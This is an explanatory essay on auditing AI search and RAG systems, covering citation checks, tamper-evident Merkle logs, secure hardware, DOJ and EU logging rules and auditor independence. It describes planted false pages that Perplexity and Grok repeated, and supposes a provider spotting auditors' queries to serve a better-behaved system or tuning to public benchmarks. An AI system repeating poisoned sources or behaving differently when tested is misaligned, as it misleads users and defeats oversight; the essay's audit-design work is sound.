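Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, tested how easily AI systems repeat false information by planting stories about an invented brand. PPC Land describes a fake question-and-answer session on Reddit in which the brand's founder had a Seattle workshop with 11 artisans and once sold a $36,000 paperweight for $199 by mistake. Perplexity and Grok repeated invented details of this kind. One planted source first debunked some of the lies, which made its own new lies more credible. Ahrefs has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiment is simple enough for others to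 repeat.

Auditors can try to catch such pages by rating the websites as well as the claims. Xu and colleagues used a published credibility score from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.73 for the cited pages, against 0.61 for all the results on the first page of the same search. But they had scores for only 60% of the citations. A website set up last month to influence AI answers would probably have no score, so the average would not include it.

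Agnoli and colleagues checked features of the page itself, such as a named author, a date and a funding statement. Pages cited in Google's overviews did slightly worse than its top five ordinary results on four of six measures. These features are easy to fake, and overviews that cited pages with more of them were no more accurate. A better test would be to check who runs the website, how long it has existed and what its owner gains if readers believe it.

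The same questions apply to audits. In September 2026, two firms published critical reports on Perplexity, including Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026). Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News noticed that the firms' websites looked almost identical and that the same user had submitted both reports. They also wrote that both web addresses had been registered the day before and that they could not find the firms' named leaders on LinkedIn.

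The commenters are anonymous too, and their findings don't show that the figures are wrong. Trellner described its method in detail, though it tested Perplexity's models through a developer service rather than the app most people use. Its page counts come from lists that the three websites publish, so anyone can recount them. Until an identifiable researcher recounts them, neither report is good evidence about Perplexity.

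### What an outside audit can't see

An outside auditor sees the question, the answer and the cited pages, but not the full prompt given to the model. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims in Google's answers to weather queries. They think Google took the figures from its own weather data instead. If so, the answers may have been right even though the citations were misleading. The auditors had to infer the source because they had no list of what the model had received.

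The weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, which was sometimes days after Google wrote the answer. Saving pages immediately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the system may have used an older copy from its index. An auditor who finds "30 June 2025" on a page cited for 2027 may need an archived copy to tell whether the system misread the page or the page was corrected later.

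A support check also doesn't test whether a source is authentic. To detect a forged letter, the auditor would have to contact the regulator, which is feasible for twenty important claims but not for 98,020.

Finally, an outside audit can measure whether cited pages support an answer, but not whether the citations are faithful, because the auditor usually can't tell whether the model used the pages. In the medical audit, overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria (correlation 0.01). Overviews with citations scored 39.2% on accuracy and completeness, and those without scored 40.4%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may have answered from memory and found citations afterwards, or that the web pages may have been outdated or incomplete, but they acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these explanations.

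Auditors can partly get around this by planting facts. No model could have learned about Ahrefs' invented brand before the company published its stories, so answers that repeated those stories must have drawn on the planted pages or copies of them. An auditor could likewise publish a harmless invented fact on a website it controls, then ask the system about it. This crude version of the substitution test shows that a system can use a retrieved page, but not whether it used the page it cited in answer to someone else's question. It also adds false information to the web, so the auditor should tell human readers on the page that the fact is invented, and delete the page afterwards.

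### Providers' replies and special treatment

Google says that AI Overviews rely on top web results and, in a passage that Xu and colleagues quote, that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". The audit by Xu and colleagues does not fully support either statement. It found unsupported claims, and 29.8% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. But the cited pages were often credible, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the product does better than many critics claim and worse than Google suggests.

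A general assurance of quality does not answer an audit, but a provider can fairly object that the auditor's questions were untypical. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, far more than most searches, so Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,714 shorter questions. Overviews without citations became rarer, but the main conclusions stayed the same. A provider can also object that the auditor's judge was too strict or that a page has changed. If the auditor publishes the answers and saved pages, both sides can examine the disputed cases.

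Providers also have a growing legal interest in audit results. Bonk (2026) reported in June that a German court had held Google liable for false AI Overview answers.

That interest is a reason to consider whether a system might behave differently when tested. A provider could recognise an auditor's account, network address or burst of automated queries, and respond with a better model or more careful searches. It could also tune its system to a public set of questions such as HealthBench. The poor results make that unlikely in this case, but a good score on public questions would be weaker evidence than the same score on new ones.

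Xu and colleagues tried to make their software look like a human user. It typed one character at a time, paused at random and started each search in a fresh browser. This makes the system less likely to treat the software differently from a person, but a fresh browser lacks the search history that might affect what an ordinary user sees.

A stronger check is to collect answers from volunteers who were using the system anyway and compare them with the answers the auditor gets from the system to similar questions. The auditor would need about 1,100 independent claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsupported claims from 11% to 15%. Volunteers may use other settings or ask harder questions, so a difference would not prove that the provider had cheated. The auditor could then put the volunteers' exact questions to the system from a test account and see whether the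 difference remains.

Providers can also improve their results without treating auditors differently from other users. If auditors publish only a support score, they will reward a system that writes its answer first and then finds citations for it as much as one that reads the documents first.

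## Auditing provenance from the system's own records

An auditor who can read the operator's records and rerun the system can find out whether it read the documents first or added citations afterwards. For each answer, the auditor needs these records:

| Record | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Saved file and passage, with hash values | Comparing what the system retrieved with the original, even if the web page has since changed |
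| Custody record | Finding the step at which something changed |
| Query, including any searches the model wrote itself | Repeating the search |
| Ranked results, including those just below the cut-off | Seeing whether the search found contrary evidence that never reached the model |
| Full prompt | Checking everything the model received, including labels and hidden instructions |
| Model version and settings | Running the same model again |
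| Answer as displayed | Checking that the user saw the same wording and citations |

Some of these records become less useful over time. Companies retire old models, and a version number is little help once nobody can run that version.

### An audit of the regulator's letter

The auditor, not the operator, should choose which answers to examine. The operator should also hand over hash values of all its records before it learns which answers were chosen, so that no employee can alter the relevant records first.

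Suppose the auditor chooses the answer that gave the buyer 30 June 2027. The auditor should first ask the regulator for its own copy of the letter, using contact details from the regulator's official website, because a forger could have put a false phone number on the letterhead. If the regulator has the same letter, the letter is authentic. If it finds nothing, forgery becomes much more likely, although offices sometimes lose letters. The auditor should also ask whether the certificate is still in force, since even a genuine letter from 2024 can't show that.

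Next, the auditor compares the regulator's copy, the scan that the crawler saved, the text that software read from the scan, and the passage in the prompt. Hash values can show that the saved scan is the file the crawler logged, but a person has to check its wording, date, file number and signature against the regulator's copy. The change happened between the first two consecutive versions that differ. If the date is 2025 in the regulator's copy but 2027 in the scan, somebody changed it before the crawl. If the scan has the correct date and the extracted text has 2027, the operator's software misread the scan, and the reseller did nothing wrong.

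The auditor then rebuilds the prompt from the question, the passages and the template, and compares its hash with the logged one. A match shows that the records are consistent with each other, but not that the model received this prompt, because an operator could have made up a consistent set later. The auditor can also repeat the search if the operator kept a copy of the index from the day of the answer. Without that copy, documents the operator has since added or removed may change the ranking.

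Running the prompt again tests whether the recorded model gives the recorded answer. One run isn't enough, because most systems choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences between runs can also change the text. If the auditor runs the prompt 20 times and the model answers 2027 in most of them, the record is plausible. If it never answers 2027, the auditor can be 95% confident that this model gives that answer less than about 14% of the time with this prompt. Most likely, part of the prompt is missing or the recorded version number is wrong. The auditor also needs 20 runs without the letter, because a model that answers 2027 anyway would pass the first test whether or not the letter was in the prompt.

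Finally, the auditor does the substitution test, changing 2027 to 2030 in every copy of the letter and running the prompt another 20 times. The answers indicate whether the model now takes the date from the letter or from memory. They are strong evidence of where it got the date when it answered the buyer only if the logged prompt and model version are correct.

Software can do the 60 runs at little cost, so an auditor could test thousands of answers this way. Contacting regulators is slow, so the auditor would do that only for a random sample of the entries that read "confirmed with the regulator". If 1% of those entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

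A sample from the log can't reveal an answer that the operator never logged. Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's accounts. They trace entries back to invoices to catch invented sales, and they also trace delivery notes forward to the accounts to catch unrecorded ones. An auditor of an AI system can likewise collect answers that users saved and check whether they appear in the log.

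### Logs that an operator can't secretly rewrite

These tests are of little use if the operator can edit its records after the buyer complains. A Merkle tree makes such edits detectable by combining the hash values of all the entries in a log into a single value, called the root, which changes if any entry changes. For a log with eight entries, the software computes a hash value for each entry, joins neighbouring values in pairs and hashes each pair to get four new values. It then repeats the process to get two values and finally the root.

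To prove that the log contains entry 3, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three hash values: h4, h12 (computed from h1 and h2) and h5678 (computed from the last four entries). The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, and then computes:

```
h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the root that the operator published, the log contains the entry. The auditor never sees the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash value to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 (2²⁰ is just over a million), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

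A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries to a log, without changing or removing earlier ones. If the log had four entries yesterday, with root h1234, and has eight today, the operator supplies h5678, the hash of the four new entries. The auditor hashes h1234 and h5678 together and gets today's root only if the first four entries are unchanged. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defines both kinds of proof in its standard for public logs of website certificates.

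The operator has to publish the root somewhere outside its control, for example once an hour with an independent time stamp. After that, it can't replace an entry unless it finds another that produces the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. It can still change an entry before the root is published. It could also keep two logs and show each auditor a different root, but auditors who compare roots would notice. In IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates, outside parties check a log, add their own signatures to its root, and may keep full copies.

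A Merkle tree can't show that an entry was true when somebody made it. If an employee enters "confirmed with the regulator" without contacting anyone, the tree preserves the false entry. Another IETF document, *SCITT Architecture* (2026), describes services that record signed statements about products in such logs, and compares registration to notarising a document. The service checks that a statement meets its policy before recording it, much as a notary checks who is signing a document without investigating whether its contents are true. An operator could also have a qualified person certify its log for a US court under Rule 902(13), but the certification wouldn't show whether the regulator had confirmed anything.

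The tree also can't show that the log is complete, because an operator that never logs an embarrassing answer can still publish a valid root. As a partial remedy, the system could give the user a signed receipt with each answer, promising to log it within an hour. If the operator can't prove after that hour that the log contains the answer, the receipt is evidence of an omission. The number of entries should also match independent counts, such as the number of queries that customers paid for.

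### Secure hardware

The auditor still has to rely on the operator's word that the model received the logged prompt. Secure hardware can reduce that reliance. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key from the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An auditor who has inspected the code can check that the operator is running that program by comparing the code's hash with the one in the attestation.

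The protected program could then assemble the prompt, run the model and sign a record of the prompt and the answer. It could also sign the root of a Merkle tree built from the document collection, to cover the search. This approach normally slows the system much less than a cryptographic proof of the same calculation would.

The main weakness is that the machine may belong to the operator, whom the auditor has reason to distrust. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, in some cases by attaching equipment to them. Having a separate cloud company run the hardware is therefore safer, though the auditor must then trust that company and the manufacturer. The hardware also cannot detect forgeries, so it would still sign a record containing the reseller's forged letter.

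### Zero-knowledge proofs of retrieval

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince an auditor that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. It needs no special processor. For retrieval, the operator first publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers every passage and its embedding. When the buyer asks a question, the operator proves that the ten passages in the prompt scored highest among all those under that root, without revealing anything about the others to the auditor.

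Such a proof could show that the operator didn't skip a withdrawal notice to favour a paying customer's page, but not that the notice was in the collection or that the model used any of the ten passages.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. Proving what the model did is much harder than proving what the search did, because the model performs far more operations. Comparing one question with a million passages, each with an embedding of 1,000 numbers, takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so reading ten passages of 800 tokens takes about 1.1 quadrillion operations, more than 500,000 times as many as the search.

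It is therefore more realistic to prove only the search, and perhaps only for disputed answers. Most large systems save time by comparing the question with only part of the index, so the operator can prove that the software ran this partial search correctly, but not that it found the ten best passages.

### What US prosecutors will look for

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (which the department now calls "Super Intelligence"). *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the memo, in which Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did, and of what the people around it ordered, decided and were warned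 about. The memo's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The audit of the regulator's letter is close to what those questions describe, but the memo doesn't oblige anyone to make such an audit possible. The memo creates no new legal duties, and *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. The memo matters when prosecutors are already examining a company, and they may then credit a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. An operator that can reconstruct its answers would have a better defence, which gives it an incentive to keep records.

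Default settings can delete the evidence long before then. Robinson (2026) notes in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* that Microsoft's identity service keeps sign-in and audit logs for seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid ones, unless a company saves them elsewhere. If the buyer discovers after two months that the certificate has lapsed, the operator may be unable to establish even who was signed in when "confirmed" was entered. An AI agent may have made the entry, and New York's financial regulator warned on the same day as the memo that it may not always be possible to tell a user's action from an agent's. A custody record should therefore state whether a person or an AI agent made each entry.

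### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amending regulation postponed this requirement, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026. It now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law (Annex I). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

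Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have a similar six-month minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary.

These duties probably wouldn't cover the buyer's question, because looking up a supplier's certificate is not in itself a high-risk use. Where they do apply, they leave open much of what the logs must contain. *Article 12* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must record which reference database they searched and which input produced a match. Other systems need only be able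 to log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation. The equivalent list for RAG would include the document collection, the query and the retrieved passages, but the article doesn't provide one.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft international standard for logging that covers error codes, attempts at recovery, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A RAG system can give the wrong date without producing an error code, so an operator could log all of these items and still have no record of the passage that led to the mistake.

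*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the buyer's company, for example, the log might contain a warning about the letter but not whether the manager who approved the order saw the warning. The gap the paper identifies is real, though its reading of Article 12 is not settled law.

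The retention period is also short compared with the time regulators have to act. Under the amended Act, only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the rules against many systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and against AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. It can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep data, but the order can't restore data the company has already deleted. An operator that kept its logs for only six months could be investigated four years later, after the relevant logs have been deleted.

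### Privacy, zero data retention and trade secrets

Records that help an auditor can also harm users. A log of the buyer's questions would reveal which suppliers it was considering and when it planned to order, and other users' logs could reveal their health or legal problems. Keeping everything for five years would therefore help auditors but put users' privacy at risk. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for companies' data retention schedules, which at least gives them a legal reason to keep logs that long.

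Keeping no records also causes problems. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that US agencies that create no records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight. The Justice Department memo raises a similar concern about zero data retention, under which a model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. According to Robinson, prosecutors should ask whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. The operator of a RAG system can still keep its own copy of the prompt, but that may be the only copy, in which case nobody else can confirm it.

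A Merkle tree can ease the conflict, because the operator can delete an entry and keep its hash, which leaves the root unchanged. The software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the entry. Otherwise, someone could work out a short entry from its hash. If they suspect that it is one of a hundred dates, for example, they can hash all hundred and see which one matches.

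The system could also give the user the full record, consisting of the prompt, the passages and the random number, along with the answer. The operator would keep only the hash value. In a dispute, the user could give the record to an auditor, who would check it against the published root. This suits companies with lawyers better than individuals, who are more likely to lose the file. It also reveals the operator's prompt template to every user, which many operators would refuse to allow.

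Operators risk their trade secrets less by showing records to auditors than by showing them to customers, because auditors can work on the operator's premises, sign confidentiality agreements and publish results without revealing the ranking formula. The draft logging standard that VDE describes would let outsiders see logs only if they had permission and could guarantee that they would store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding the passages used to produce one disputed answer, especially when they came from the public web.

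### Who should do the audit

The operator can audit itself most easily, since it already has the records and can test every new version before release. But its staff would be judging their employer's product, and a bad result could become evidence in a customer's lawsuit. Large companies face the same problem with internal auditors of their accounts. These auditors commonly report to a committee of the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine, but shareholders still expect an outside audit.

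An outside firm that the operator pays has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it next year's contract. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made independent board members responsible for hiring and paying a listed US company's auditor. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate after five years, and created an oversight board to inspect audit firms. An AI company could adopt the first three rules voluntarily, but the inspections would require an outside body.

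The amended EU Act more sharply separates paying an assessor from appointing one. Some high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The provider pays the assessor directly, but the Commission assigns the work and can take it away if the assessor does it badly. The assessor therefore has more reason to satisfy the Commission than to satisfy the provider. These assessments test whether a system meets the Act's requirements rather than whether its citations are faithful, but the same arrangement could work for citation audits.

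A government regulator doesn't need the operator's business and can compel it to hand over records. The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors. It has a small financial interest in finding fault because it can recover its costs from a company only if it finds non-compliance, though the fines go to the general EU budget. The conflict of interest is more serious when the disputed source is the government's own. If an AI system's answer contradicts a ministry's false statistics, an agency of the same government is a poor judge of which is right. Governments also lack the staff to check millions of answers. In finance, they mostly set the rules and inspect the auditors, while private firms examine the accounts.

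The publisher of a source knows best whether a document is genuine, but its interests could bias its answer. A certificate regulator that mistyped a date might prefer to call the letter a forgery. News publishers that are suing AI companies or selling them licences may benefit from bad results, and the broadcasters behind the EBU's audit were assessing systems that compete with them for readers. A publisher is therefore more useful as a source of evidence than as the auditor. The auditor can ask it whether it issued the letter and what date is on its copy, and can also request the mail register or the certificate file.

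Financial auditors similarly ask banks to confirm the balances that a company reports. Auditing standards require the auditor to control the exchange, because the company could otherwise supply the reply itself. In 2003, Bank of America denied writing a letter that seemed to confirm that a subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had about €3.95 billion in an account there. The money did not exist. An AI auditor who let the reseller pass the question on to the regulator could be deceived in the same way.
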